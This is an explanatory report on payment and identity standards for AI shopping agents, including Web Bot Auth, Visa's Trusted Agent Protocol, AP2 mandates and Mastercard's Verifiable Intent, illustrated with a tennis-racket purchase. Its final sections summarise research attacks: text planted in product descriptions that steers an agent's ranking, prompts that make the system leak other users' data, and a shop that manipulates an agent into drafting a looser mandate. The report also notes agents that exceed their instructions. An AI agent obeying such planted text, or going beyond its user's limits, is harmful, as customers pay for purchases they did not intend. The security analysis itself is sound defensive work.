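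3. It computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) and sends the request with three extra lines, which hold the signature, the list of what it covers and the directory's address.
4. The shop, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and finds the key that matches the hash. It saves a copy for later visits.
5. It rebuilds *m* from the request it received, runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) and checks that the signature has not expired.

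The expiry time limits how long someone who copies the request can reuse its signature. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. They warn that a signature covering only the shop's domain name is valid for any page or action on that site until it expires. Someone who copied it while the agent was looking at rackets could attach it to an order. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page's address and the request's method, which distinguishes reading a page from submitting a form. To protect the form's contents, such as the quantity or delivery address, it must also include and sign a hash of them. The draft requires neither precaution, partly because most automated traffic only reads pages.

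A one-time value, or nonce, gives stronger protection. The agent puts a new nonce in each signature, and the shop rejects any nonce it has already received. This works only if all the shop's servers share a record of used nonces. Otherwise, an attacker could send a copied request to a server that hadn't received the original. Web Bot Auth makes nonces optional too.

A shop can also attribute a valid signature to the wrong agent. An attacker could publish a key in his own directory and visit the shop once, so that the shop saves the key. He could then sign a second request with the same key but give the directory address of a well-known agent. If the shop looks up saved keys only by their hash, it will find the attacker's key, verify the signature and attribute the request to the well-known agent. That agent's operator could not notice, because the shop never fetched its directory. Shops therefore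 need to look up saved keys by both hash and directory address.

If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its directory, but merchants that saved a copy will keep accepting it until they refresh. In the draft's sample directory, a saved copy lasts a day, and there is no faster way to revoke a key.

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorised. It does let a shop recognise a returning visitor, even after the operator changes its keys, because the shop identifies the operator by its directory's address.

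### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Before shipping a $199 racket, a shop needs to know more than that the same visitor has come back. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature but adds a list of agents that Visa has approved. Lohe and Allen write in a Cloudflare blog post, *Securing agentic commerce*, that an agent must register and have its public key in a directory that Visa hosts. Mastercard hosts a separate directory for its own scheme, Agent Pay.

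Both schemes require a nonce and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. Cloudflare can check the request for the shop. It finds the key, confirms that the current time falls between the signature's start and expiry times, rejects any nonce it has seen recently, checks the label, then rebuilds the signed text and verifies the signature. In Lohe and Allen's sample request, the signature lasts an hour and covers the shop's domain name and the page's path.

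Visa's signature labels do not yet match the IETF draft. Visa uses "agent-browser-auth" and "agent-payer-auth", but the September 2026 draft requires "web-bot-auth" and allows a shop to discard signatures with any other label. Lohe and Allen's sample carries the IETF label, although the checks they list require one of Visa's. Cloudflare said it would work to keep the schemes aligned.

Visa lists three kinds of information that an approved agent can pass to the shop. The first, "agent intent", signals that the agent wants details of a particular product or wants to buy it. The agent states this purpose itself, and it may differ from what the customer wants. The second, "consumer recognition", shows whether the customer has an account or has dealt with the shop before, so the shop can treat her as logged in. The third is payment data, in whatever form the shop's checkout accepts.

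All of this information comes from the agent's side. If a thief has taken over the player's account with the agent company, the agent may well present him to the shop as a returning customer, with a valid signature. The payment label, "agent-payer-auth", has the same weakness. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*, a guide from a stablecoin company, takes it to mean that the user has authorised a specific charge at this shop. But the guide also notes that operators decide for themselves how users authorise their agents, so the shop has only the operator's word that the customer agreed.

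Cloudflare planned a ready-made rule that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot and firewall defences. This would stop shops from blocking customers, but it would also make a hijacked or misused agent more dangerous. DataDome reports that attackers have used ChatGPT's own infrastructure for an SQL injection attack, which inserts database commands into a website's input. A signature on such a request would correctly identify the agent, so the rule would let the attack past the defences most likely to catch it.

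Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* gives merchants and developers the protocol's rules and sample code. Eco reports that by April 2026 payment processors had adopted the protocol faster than individual merchants, because a processor can add it once for all its merchants. Neither source gives figures on how widely the protocol is used.

### Payment tokens with built-in limits

Payment tokens can limit what an agent spends, which recognising the agent does not do. A payment token replaces the card number, and the card network or payment company can match it to the real account. Whoever issues the token can attach limits and refuse any payment that breaks them.

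Mastercard says that in an Agent Pay checkout, the company that delivers the shop's web pages checks the agent's signature. The agent then fills in the ordinary checkout form with a token that fits the usual card fields, so the shop needs no new code. According to Eco, each token belongs to a particular agent and has session and merchant limits. Eco dates the launch to April 2025 and says the scheme reached all US Mastercard holders that November. Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) announced that Latin America and the Caribbean would follow from 2026.

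The Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe uses a Shared Payment Token, which Eco, an outside vendor, describes as tied to one merchant and a maximum amount. Eco also reports that Instant Checkout, the feature for buying inside ChatGPT, closed in March 2026, but that the protocol's specification survived.

The limits stop different kinds of misuse:

| Limit on the token | What it prevents | What it still allows |
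|---|---|---|
| One agent | A thief's program spending a stolen token | A mistake by the agent itself |
| One merchant | Spending at another shop | The wrong item from the right shop |
| Maximum amount | A charge above the limit | A bad purchase below it |

The first limit, which ties the token to an agent, works only if someone checks the agent's identity when it pays. Otherwise, the network can confirm that the token is valid but not which program submitted it.

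More than half of Visa's online payment volume used tokens by December 2025, according to Forestell, and Visa's goal is 100%. Agent tokens therefore extend a system that banks and shops already have. Whoever issues them gains influence over which agents can pay. PYMNTS calls control of this layer the "strategic prize" for the card networks.

### Know Your Agent

Banks must identify their customers under "know your customer" rules, and in 2026 the payments industry adapted the phrase to agents. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes a version from Johnny Ayers, who runs the identity company Socure. His scheme would establish who and what an agent is, confirm what it may do, keep it accountable for each action and monitor its behaviour. This goes well beyond recognising an agent, and PYMNTS observes that the identity infrastructure for it does not yet exist at scale.

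Several companies had their own systems for recognising agents. FX News Group's *Ant International introduces open-sourced Agentic Mobile Protocol* describes one from Ant International, the payments company behind the Alipay+ wallet network. The protocol gives each agent a digital identity, certifies what the agent may do and assigns a proprietary trust rating that affects how much freedom the agent gets. An agent that uses both cards and wallets could face a separate approval process for each network.

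On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they would work on making their schemes compatible. Their joint release, *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (Business Wire, 2026), sets out three areas of work: linking each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business; setting shared certification requirements for security and behaviour; and monitoring agents' transactions continuously. Part of the work will run through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform that Singapore's financial regulator convenes.

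Because the first aim says "or", an agent could meet it by being traceable only to the company that runs it. That would help a shop find someone to hold responsible but would not identify the tennis player. Each network also verifies agents and makes decisions separately, so approval by Visa would not oblige Mastercard or Ant to accept the agent. Vaughn (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, criticises the announcement for offering no specifications, governance or timeline. The criticism is fair, although the companies claimed only to have begun collaborating.

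EMVCo may eventually supply some of the missing detail. It opened a framework for agentic payments to public review until 30 September 2026, and said that later publications may cover Know Your Agent and a marker showing that an agent took part in a transaction. The marker would help banks, which may otherwise see only an ordinary card payment.

### Open directories and approved lists

Under Web Bot Auth alone, any operator can publish a key and start signing requests without permission. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), an individual draft, would let operators add a machine-readable card stating who they are, what their agent is for and how often it expects to make requests. A small company could get its shopping agent recognised on the same terms as Google's. But operators write their own cards, and an operator that has misbehaved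 can abandon its directory and open another at a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed Web Bot Auth for honest operators that want shops to recognise them.

An approved list makes it harder for an operator to start again under a new identity. VentureBeat reports that shops using the Trusted Agent Protocol check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. Eco adds that operators must prove their identity to join, and that Visa can withdraw a compromised operator's keys across the network within minutes, much faster than Web Bot Auth allows. Shops that can't investigate hundreds of agent companies themselves can rely on Visa's checks. But this lets Visa decide which agents count as trusted, and an operator it rejects may be blocked as a bot again. Eco says the specification allows for several organisations to run directories in future, which would reduce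 Visa's power if it happens.

Identity companies propose a third arrangement, in which various issuers give agents verifiable credentials and each shop uses machine-readable lists to choose which issuers to trust. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) describes Indicio's plan for this, which would also let the player's agent check the shop's agent. Indicio has demonstrated an AI agent verifying a person's credential, but it has not yet shown unfamiliar agents identifying each other and doing business at scale. Someone must also compile the lists, so the plan spreads the gatekeeper's role among more organisations without removing it.

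An open directory is probably enough for agents that are only browsing, because the shop loses little by admitting them and can slow down or block any that cause trouble. The shop has more to lose when an agent pays, and it needs someone it can pursue, which favours a list of properly vetted agents. The same signing method can serve both, so a shop could admit any signed agent to its catalogue and ask for approval only at checkout.

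### What the shop knows about the order

A shop that recognises an agent learns at most which company stands behind it, and does not learn what the customer asked for. The shop relies on the check made at registration to identify the company, because the signature alone proves only that the signer controls a listed key. Suppose the player's agent is on Visa's list, signs its request correctly, labels it as a payment and presents a token limited to Tennis Warehouse and $300. If the agent then orders the $120 child's racket, the order passes every check in this section.

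The agent could also attach a signed note of its purpose, an option Meunier and Major mention. The note would record the agent's understanding of the errand, so it would include any misunderstanding of what the player wanted. To compare the order with the player's own instructions, the shop needs a record that she approved herself, which the signed mandates of AP2 and Verifiable Intent aim to provide.

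## September 2025 to April 2026: purchase instructions as signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025 to supply that record. A customer approves a mandate, and the shop and the payment companies compare the agent's order with it. Mastercard published a closely related design, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026, and version 0.2 of AP2 followed in April.

### From three mandates to two

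AP2's first version had three kinds of mandate. An intent mandate recorded the conditions under which an agent could buy in the user's absence. A cart mandate recorded the user's approval of a particular cart, and a payment mandate gave information about the agent's purchase to the card network and the bank.

The newer version sorts mandates by who needs them. The shop receives a checkout mandate, which covers the goods. The credential provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor receive a payment mandate, which covers the money. Each kind can be open or closed:

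| | Open: limits for a purchase not yet chosen | Closed: one specific purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Acceptable shops and products | The cart that the shop signed |
| Payment mandate | Acceptable amounts, payees and cards | The amount, payee, card and a hash of the cart |

If the tennis player is present to approve the cart, the agent needs only the two closed mandates. If she is away, it needs all four, because she approves the open pair in advance and the agent signs the closed pair later.

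### Five roles and the trusted surface

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. Four appeared in the racket purchase: the shopping agent, the merchant, the credential provider and the merchant's payment processor. The fifth is the trusted surface, the screen on which a person reads and approves a mandate. AP2 calls a role "agentic" if a language model handles its communications. The shopping agent is expected to be agentic. The merchant, the processor and the credential provider may also use language models, as long as ordinary code does the checking, but the trusted surface may not use one.

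This rule follows from AP2's assumption that an attacker can manipulate any language model. If a model ran the approval screen, text hidden in a product page could make it display a $199 racket while submitting a mandate for a $900 bicycle. The player's approval would produce a valid signature for the bicycle, so the later checks would not detect the switch. Ordinary code can display the same fields it signs. But the shopping agent still drafts those fields, so the screen protects the player only if she reads it.

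The trusted surface could be part of the agent's app that runs without a language model, a bank's app, or the player's phone or browser. AP2's *agent authorization* gives verifiers two ways to trust the resulting mandate. In the user credential model, an issuer such as her bank puts a credential on her device in advance, and the device signs mandates with the matching key. One credential works with many agents, and the shop does not need a relationship with any agent company.

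In the trusted agent provider model, the company behind the agent displays the mandate and signs it with the company's own key. AP2 requires the company to prevent the agent from accessing this key. The player needs no credential and does not sign the mandate. Shops and payment companies have only the agent company's statement that she approved it, so each must decide which agent companies to trust.

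One company may play several or all of the five roles. If the agent's company also runs the trusted surface and stores the player's card, as AP2 permits, the shop depends heavily on that company's honesty and internal controls.

AP2's sample approval request for a digital wallet contains a table for the customer to read, listing a pet rabbit for $150, and the mandate content that her wallet will sign. The agent assembles both, so a wallet that displayed the table without comparing it with the mandate could mislead her. AP2's general rule avoids this by requiring the surface, here the wallet, to show her the mandate content itself.

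### SD-JWT and selective disclosure

AP2 and Verifiable Intent both write mandates as SD-JWTs. A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a set of named fields with a digital signature. "SD" stands for selective disclosure, which means signing hashes in place of fields that the holder may want to conceal.

For each such field, the signing software picks a random value *r*, called a salt, and computes a hash:

*d* = H(*r*, *name*, *value*)

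When the agent presents the mandate, it passes on only the salts and values that the verifier needs.

Suppose the player would accept any of three shops. When the agent buys from Tennis Warehouse, it reveals only that name. The salts stop Tennis Warehouse from identifying the other two by hashing its competitors' names. The signing software may also add decoy hashes that match nothing, to hide how many shops were on the list. In AP2's sample mandates, the agent can hide the alternatives but not the fact that a restriction exists. If the agent reveals no names from the list, the shop must treat the test as failed.

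SD-JWTs also support key binding, which ties a mandate to one agent. An open mandate includes the agent's public key in a field named "cnf". To use the mandate, the agent signs a closed one with its private key and includes "sd_hash", a hash of the open mandate. A thief with a copy of the open mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key, and nobody can move the agent's signature to an open mandate with looser limits. To guard against replay, the closed mandates in AP2's samples also name the intended recipient and contain a one-time value. FARIGATE, a vendor whose software checks agents' payments, enforces these two fields when a mandate includes them, and otherwise records the check as skipped rather than passed.

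SD-JWT is a finished IETF standard, RFC 9901, but SD-JWT VC, which defines how to use it for verifiable credentials, was still at draft version 22 in October 2026, according to the references in *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines* (2026). AP2's method of chaining an open mandate to a closed one relies on Delegate SD-JWT, an individual draft. Companies that build on AP2 now may therefore have to revise their software.

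### When the player is present

If the player waits while her agent shops, the purchase proceeds as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and Tennis Warehouse signs a record of the items, prices and terms. Call this signed record *J*.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and chooses one.
3. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the same hash, *h* = H(*J*), normally computed with SHA-256.
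4. The trusted surface displays the mandates. The player approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the surface signs both.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token. The provider may first send the mandate to the card network to obtain a token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks the mandate against the cart and starts the payment.
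7. The shop's processor confirms that the payment mandate inside the token belongs to this cart, and then collects the money.

The hash appears as "checkout_hash" in one mandate and "transaction_id" in the other. If the agent changes the cart after the player approves it, the new *J* has a different hash and the shop refuses the order. If a thief attaches the player's payment mandate to his own cart, the processor finds the mismatch. The shop must compare against the latest version of the cart, so a mandate for an earlier price stops working when the price changes.

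The bank, the shop or the credential provider may ask for a further check, such as a 3-D Secure challenge. The trusted surface then shows the player the challenge, and the agent cannot answer it for her.

### When the player is absent

For a purchase in her absence, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks she wants, and she must confirm it. The signing then happens in two stages:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate containing her limits. Both include the agent's public key, and the payment mandate also includes a hash of the open checkout mandate, which links the two.
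2. The trusted surface displays them, the player approves, and the surface signs. She can now leave.
3. The agent later finds a racket and balls and fills a cart, and the shop signs *J*.
4. The agent drafts closed mandates containing *h* and signs them with its private key.
5. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks them and returns a token.
6. It sends the token and the open and closed checkout mandates to the shop.
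7. The shop checks the cart against the limits, and its processor verifies the payment mandates and both hashes before collecting the money.

The language model does not need direct access to the agent's private key. In AP2's suggested design, the model sends each closed mandate to an ordinary program, which checks the mandate before signing it. If a manipulated model submits a bad cart, the program can refuse to sign, provided the cart breaks a limit that the program tests.

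AP2 divides the checks as follows:

| Verifier | In both flows | Also when the player is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | Signature on the payment mandate | Signature on the open payment mandate, the agent's key and the payment limits |
| Merchant | Signature on the checkout mandate; *h* against the latest cart | Signature on the open checkout mandate, the agent's key and the limits on shops and products |
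| Merchant's payment processor | Whether the payment token is for this cart | The hash that links the payment to the open checkout mandate |

A verifier that does not recognise a limit must treat it as failed. It can then return an "unresolved_constraint" error, which may bring the player back to approve the closed mandates herself. The shop can also ask her to confirm if it is unsure it can meet her needs, for example because she did not specify an exact product.

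Another error means that the shop doesn't support mandates, and the agent may then fall back on an ordinary checkout. An attacker might want to force this fallback to avoid the checks. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider shopping standard that can use AP2, an attempt to complete the order without mandates must fail once the shop and the shopping platform have agreed to use them (*ap2 mandates*, 2026). But in the version dated 25 August 2026, UCP activates mandates only if both sides list them as supported.

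### Receipts and repeated use

After accepting or rejecting a mandate, the shop signs a checkout receipt and the processor signs a payment receipt. Each receipt records who issued it, when, whether the mandate succeeded, and the hash of the closed mandate. If the mandate was rejected, the receipt includes an error code. A successful checkout receipt adds the order number, and a successful payment receipt adds confirmation numbers from the processor and the network. Successful receipts show that these companies accepted the order and payment, but not what the buyer received.

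The agent also needs receipts to know whether it may retry a purchase. An open mandate for one racket should allow the agent to buy only one, so AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected. AP2 also requires the agent's software to protect these receipts from the language model.

This protection is weaker than the others because it relies partly on the agent's own software, which AP2 treats as a possible attacker. The credential provider, the network and the processor may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. A faulty agent could sign two $200 carts at the same time under a $300 limit. Each cart would pass the amount test on its own, and only a verifier with a record of the first would detect that the second exceeds the limit.

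### Ten constraints and their tests

A constraint is a limit in a mandate that a verifier's code can test. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two, which apply to the shop and the goods. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines another eight:

| Constraint | Test |
|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The shop is among the revealed names |
| Line items | The cart contains the required quantities of acceptable products and nothing else |
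| Allowed payees | The payee is on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The company that starts the bank payment is on the list |
| Amount range | The amount is within the range and in the same currency |
| Budget | This payment and all earlier ones under the mandate stay within a total |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the agent has not exceeded the permitted number of uses |
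| Reference | The payment belongs to the linked open checkout mandate |
| Execution date | The payment date falls within the permitted period |

The line-item test compares product identifiers. An entry can also include a title such as "adult racket", but the shop's code does not test it. The code must also handle products that fit more than one entry. Suppose one entry accepts either balls or grip tape, another accepts only balls, and the cart contains one of each product. If the code assigns the balls to the first entry, the remaining grip tape does not match the second, and the shop wrongly rejects a valid cart.

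AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, which finds the largest number of items that the code can match to entries without using anything twice. If *F* is that number, *q*ᵢ is the quantity that entry *i* requires and *n*ⱼ is the quantity of product *j* in the cart, the cart passes when:

*F* = Σ*q*ᵢ = Σ*n*ⱼ

A missing item makes *F* less than the required total, and an unwanted extra item makes it less than the total in the cart. The test fails in either case.

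AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which looks like dollars, and its sample budget is 1000.00. Two companies could therefore read the same limit as amounts that differ by a factor of 100. Another problem is that a payment mandate may omit the date. FARIGATE says its software tests the current date in that case, and describes this as stricter than AP2's software kit.

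Enforcing a mandate's budget and recurrence limits also requires a reliable record of past payments. A credential provider checking a monthly purchase must know how much the agent has already spent and how often it has used the mandate. If payments go through two providers that don't share this record, each could approve spending up to the full budget.

### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard announced a mandate format on 5 March 2026. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, writes that the company worked on it with Google and aligned it with AP2, but designed it to work with other protocols as well. AP2 specifies what each party does during a payment, while Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) focuses on the credentials that the parties check and leaves message delivery to other systems.

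The credentials form a chain with up to three layers. A purchase that the player confirms herself uses the first two, which Mastercard calls "immediate" mode. A purchase in her absence, or "autonomous" mode, uses all three:

| Layer | Who signs it | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | Identity details such as her email, the last four digits of her card, the card scheme and her device's public key | About a year |
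| 2, immediate | Her device | The final cart and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, autonomous | Her device | Her limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, autonomous only | The agent | The final payment for the network and, separately, the final cart for the shop | About 5 minutes |

Each layer contains the key that must sign the next. According to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a paper on managing the financial risk of agents, a verifier checks the signatures, the hashes that link one layer to the next and the expiry dates, and then compares the final purchase with the limits disclosed to it. The two parts of layer 3 share a hash of the cart, as AP2's checkout and payment mandates do.

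The lifetimes shorten as the authority becomes more specific. The first layer confirms facts about the player and her card that may hold for months, while a signed payment should need only minutes. In immediate mode, layer 2 does not include an agent key because the agent only forwards what the player has signed.

Selective disclosure applies between the layers as well as within them. The card network receives the final payment and the limits it needs to check. The shop receives the final cart and the limits on shops and products.

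AP2's version 0.2 closely resembles this design. In both, the player approves limits that include the agent's public key, the agent signs the final purchase, and one hash links the cart to the payment. Mastercard's chain of trust always starts with a credential provider, while AP2 also lets the agent's company vouch for the player. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that allows the agent to complete its task, and its sample open mandates last one hour.

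A Google payments executive quoted by Fourez calls the two designs compatible, but software for one may not accept a mandate from the other without conversion. Revka, a third-party package with its own code for Mastercard's format, labels one limit "mandate.checkout.allowed_merchant", while AP2 labels it "checkout.allowed_merchants". AP2 requires verifiers to reject constraints they don't recognize, so even this small difference would make a direct exchange fail.

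Descriptions of Mastercard's format also differ on the number of constraint types. An example in the company's software is described as covering "all 5 constraint types". Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in a later summary of the specification, list seven: allowed merchants, line items, allowed payees, amount ranges, budgets, recurrence and a reference to a linked mandate. All seven have counterparts in AP2, which adds limits on payment instruments, payment initiation providers and execution dates.

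### Three carts under one mandate

Suppose the player signs an autonomous mandate for "a racket and balls, at most $300, from Tennis Warehouse". Her signed limits contain the allowed shop and a maximum of 30,000 cents. The racket's size appears only as descriptive text. For a cart from shop *p* with total *t*, the agent's order passes if:

*p* = Tennis Warehouse and *t* ≤ 30,000

| Cart | Shop test | Amount test | Result |
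|---|---|---|---|
| Adult racket at $199 and balls at $14 | Tennis Warehouse is allowed | 21,300 ≤ 30,000 | Pass |
| Adult racket at $296 and balls at $14 | Tennis Warehouse is allowed | 31,000 > 30,000 | Fail |
| Child's racket at $266 and balls at $14 | Tennis Warehouse is allowed | 28,000 ≤ 30,000 | Pass |

In AP2, the credential provider would stop the $310 purchase before the shop receives a payment token, because the maximum is in the payment mandate. It would return a signed rejection, and the agent could look for a cheaper racket. The shop receives only the checkout mandate, which contains no maximum, so it could not have caught this error by checking that mandate.

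The $280 cart passes because neither test involves size. Mastercard's format includes a line-item constraint, but its overview does not list product details among the machine-enforceable limits.

With AP2's line-item constraint, the player could instead approve a list of adult rackets and a list of balls, with one item to be bought from each. For the $213 cart, assuming its products are on those lists, the code matches both items and *F* = 2. For the $280 cart, it matches only the balls, so *F* = 1 and the shop must refuse. If the agent's draft included the child's racket and the player approved that draft, *F* would be 2 and the mistake would pass.

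Only the shop runs this product test at the time of sale, because the payment companies do not see the items. The shop also profits if the sale goes through. AP2 partly addresses this conflict of interest by keeping signed records that let someone else repeat the test in a dispute. But a shop that ignores the test could still ship the wrong racket before any dispute begins.

### New constraints and work at the FIDO Alliance

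AP2 allows others to define new constraints, provided they give each one a unique name, list its fields and specify how a verifier tests it. For example, a group of sports shops could define a constraint on racket size. To accept orders that use it, Tennis Warehouse would have to publish sizes in a consistent form and install software that recognises the constraint. Until then, it would have to reject every order with that constraint, including orders for the right size. This prevents an agent from bypassing a constraint by choosing a shop whose software does not recognise it, but it also discourages customers from using new constraints before most shops support them.

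Borthwick and Msebenzi propose constraints on conditions outside the purchase in *Verifiable Intent — environment.\* Constraint Family*, an individual internet draft from August 2026. A mandate to buy shares might be valid even when the exchange has suspended trading, as might a mandate to pay from an empty digital wallet. In their design, an outside service signs a statement about the market or wallet, and the verifier checks the statement before testing the usual limits. The mandate also sets a maximum age for the statement, because conditions may change after it is signed.

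This would be useful for trading and digital currencies, but less so for card purchases, where the bank already checks the available funds. The verifier would also have to trust the outside service, whose failure could block a valid payment. Borthwick has disclosed a patent that covers the wallet check but, according to the draft, not the wider family of constraints.

The FIDO Alliance's Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group and Payments Technical Working Group are to continue standardising AP2. AP2's documentation lists further development of the code samples and software kit, but no date for a FIDO standard. Google's sample agents exchange mandates but use mock payment providers, so no real money moves.

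Fourez wrote in March 2026 that Mastercard would also add Verifiable Intent to its own Agent Pay product in the coming months and continue working with industry bodies on related standards. This plan is not evidence that shops were already relying on the mandates.

### What a valid mandate proves

A valid mandate proves that the holder of a trusted key signed specific limits or a specific cart, and that nobody has changed them since. When the player is absent, the agent's signature also proves that something with access to its private key chose the final cart. If all the verifiers work correctly, the purchase satisfies every constraint they tested. The purchase of the child's racket can pass all of these checks.

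*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing agents' transactions, separates permission to pay from the result of the purchase. In one of its examples, a user authorises an agent to buy a replacement laptop charger for up to $60 from approved merchants. The Verifiable Intent credentials pass every check, which establishes that the agent was allowed to pay. The agent itself reports that the charger matches the request, and *RAILS* records that claim separately.

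As with the older methods, whether the right person approved the purchase depends on enrolment, which both specifications leave out. AP2 leaves issuing user credentials to other standards, and Mastercard excludes key management and enrolment by credential providers. Under AP2's trusted agent provider model, the company could also have signed without asking the player.

AP2 also doesn't specify how the shopping agent works out what the player wants and turns it into mandate content. This is a major omission for the intent check, because later tests can only use the limits she approved, and prompt injection can influence the draft before she sees it. In the racket example, the constraints would still limit each purchase the verifiers allow to $300 at Tennis Warehouse.

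Neither specification defines who should bear a loss. AP2 provides records for a dispute but leaves others to set the procedure and how long companies must keep the records. It also excludes the transfer of a mandate from one shopping agent to another. Merchants and trusted surfaces may accept only agents they trust, but AP2 leaves that choice to the surrounding commerce protocol.

Withdrawing permission is also difficult. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates, but it does not specify how an external trusted surface, such as a bank's app, could let them do this. If the player stops trusting her agent, she may have to ask that agent's software to cancel the mandate, ask her bank to block the payment, or wait for the mandate to expire.

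## 2026: purchases that pass every signature check and are still wrong

The shopping agent drafts the limits that its customer approves and, when she is away, the purchase that must satisfy them. If the agent misunderstands what she wants, both can contain the same mistake. The shop and the payment companies then find that the purchase is within the limits and accept the order.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls the missing check "semantic intent verification" and lists it first among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. Card payments have long had a similar weakness. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) uses the industry's term "first-party fraud" for cases in which the authorised party causes the loss and checking identities therefore does not help.

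A purchase can be properly signed and still wrong for at least three reasons. Someone may manipulate the agent, usually by planting text where the agent will read it. The agent may misread an honest request, or it may understand its instructions and go beyond them. The shop that receives the order can rarely tell which of these happened, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the agent misunderstood the request, removing hostile text does nothing. A clearer request may help in that case, but it will not restrain an agent that disregards it.

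### Text planted in a product description

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a working purchase system on AP2's first version and attacked it in two ways. The shopping agent, merchant, credential provider and payment processor were separate agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The customer always asked for a new pair of outdoor basketball shoes, and all the data were invented.

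In ten ordinary runs, the agent ranked suitable shoes first. Debi and colleagues then added instructions to one product's description, and that product came first in all ten runs. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted something the customer had asked for, such as a brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the effect of the planted text is less clear. A merchant could carry out this attack by editing only its own product descriptions, without access to keys, cards or mandates, and the resulting mandates would be valid.

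In the second attack, a dishonest customer wrote prompts meant to make the system reveal other people's stored details. The system exposed another user's data in two of ten runs and made partial attempts to retrieve such data in three more. A language model was deciding whose records to release, a flaw that has little to do with mandates. Ordinary code should have limited each lookup to the signed-in account.

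Ten runs per condition is a small sample. Ten successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 100% for the true rate, and two in ten give about 3% to 56%. These ranges apply only to one shopping request and to attack text that the researchers wrote by hand. By late 2026, Google had also released two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, and the experiment does not show whether they would resist the same text.

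Debi and colleagues measured rankings rather than completed purchases. Their customer was present and had to approve the cart, so she might have noticed the wrong brand. A customer who had delegated the choice and left could not have. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often these attacks succeed, but good evidence that AP2's signatures don't stop them, because the manipulation happens before anyone signs.

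### Forty-eight threats to AP2

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined AP2 version 0.2 much more broadly. They went through each stage of a purchase and listed 48 threats in five groups: 10 that distort what a mandate means, 9 that make an action appear to come from the wrong authority, 13 that compromise the software or directories the parties rely on, 9 that misuse or confuse the state of a transaction, and 7 that leave too little evidence for a dispute.

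AP2 leaves much of the system's design to the company building it, and that design determines which threats apply. The simplest of the five designs in the study has one agent on each side. Another gives each agent its own tool server, which it reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect language models to outside software. The other three split each agent into specialised sub-agents, put a marketplace in front of many sellers, or have both sides use the same tool server. If a shared server is compromised, it can influence the buyer's search and the shop's prices in the same purchase. In a marketplace, the signed record may name only the marketplace, even though a hidden seller set the terms.

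Aviv and colleagues rated eight of the threats high in at least one design and built five demonstrations that together cover all eight. In the demonstration closest to the racket purchase, a customer asks her shopping agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 while she is away. The agent includes a sub-agent that is supposed to compare the proposed limits with her request, but an update has loosened its instructions. A dishonest shop's listing and price quote lead the agent to draft a mandate with a ceiling of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money. The approval screen presents both as headroom for the checkout. She approves, relying on the shop's explanation and her own agent's lack of warning, and the shop sells her the same camera for $80.

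In this case, the trusted surface showed the customer the wider limits and the customer agreed to them, so a later investigator would find a genuine approval of an $80 ceiling.

The other four demonstrations attack different parts of the system:

| Target | Result | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A credential provider that shares a tool server with competing shops | A competitor gets the provider to perform operations reserved for another role | Tie each tool to one server and require callers to sign their identity and role |
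| A credential provider that serves many shops | One shop obtains payment tokens belonging to another shop's customer | Record which shop owns each token and refuse requests from the rest |
| The step in which an agent finds the shop's AP2 service | The purchase runs under version 0.1, without the newer replay defences | Accept only an exact match with the approved version, and otherwise stop |
| Risk information sent with a payment | A thief with a stolen card avoids the extra check meant for the cardholder | Accept risk information only if an authorised party has signed it |

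Only the camera purchase differs from what a genuine customer wanted. The stolen card is a failure of delegation, since the cardholder never authorised anything, and the tokens leaked because customers' data was poorly separated. The signatures remain valid in all five demonstrations.

### How the threats were scored

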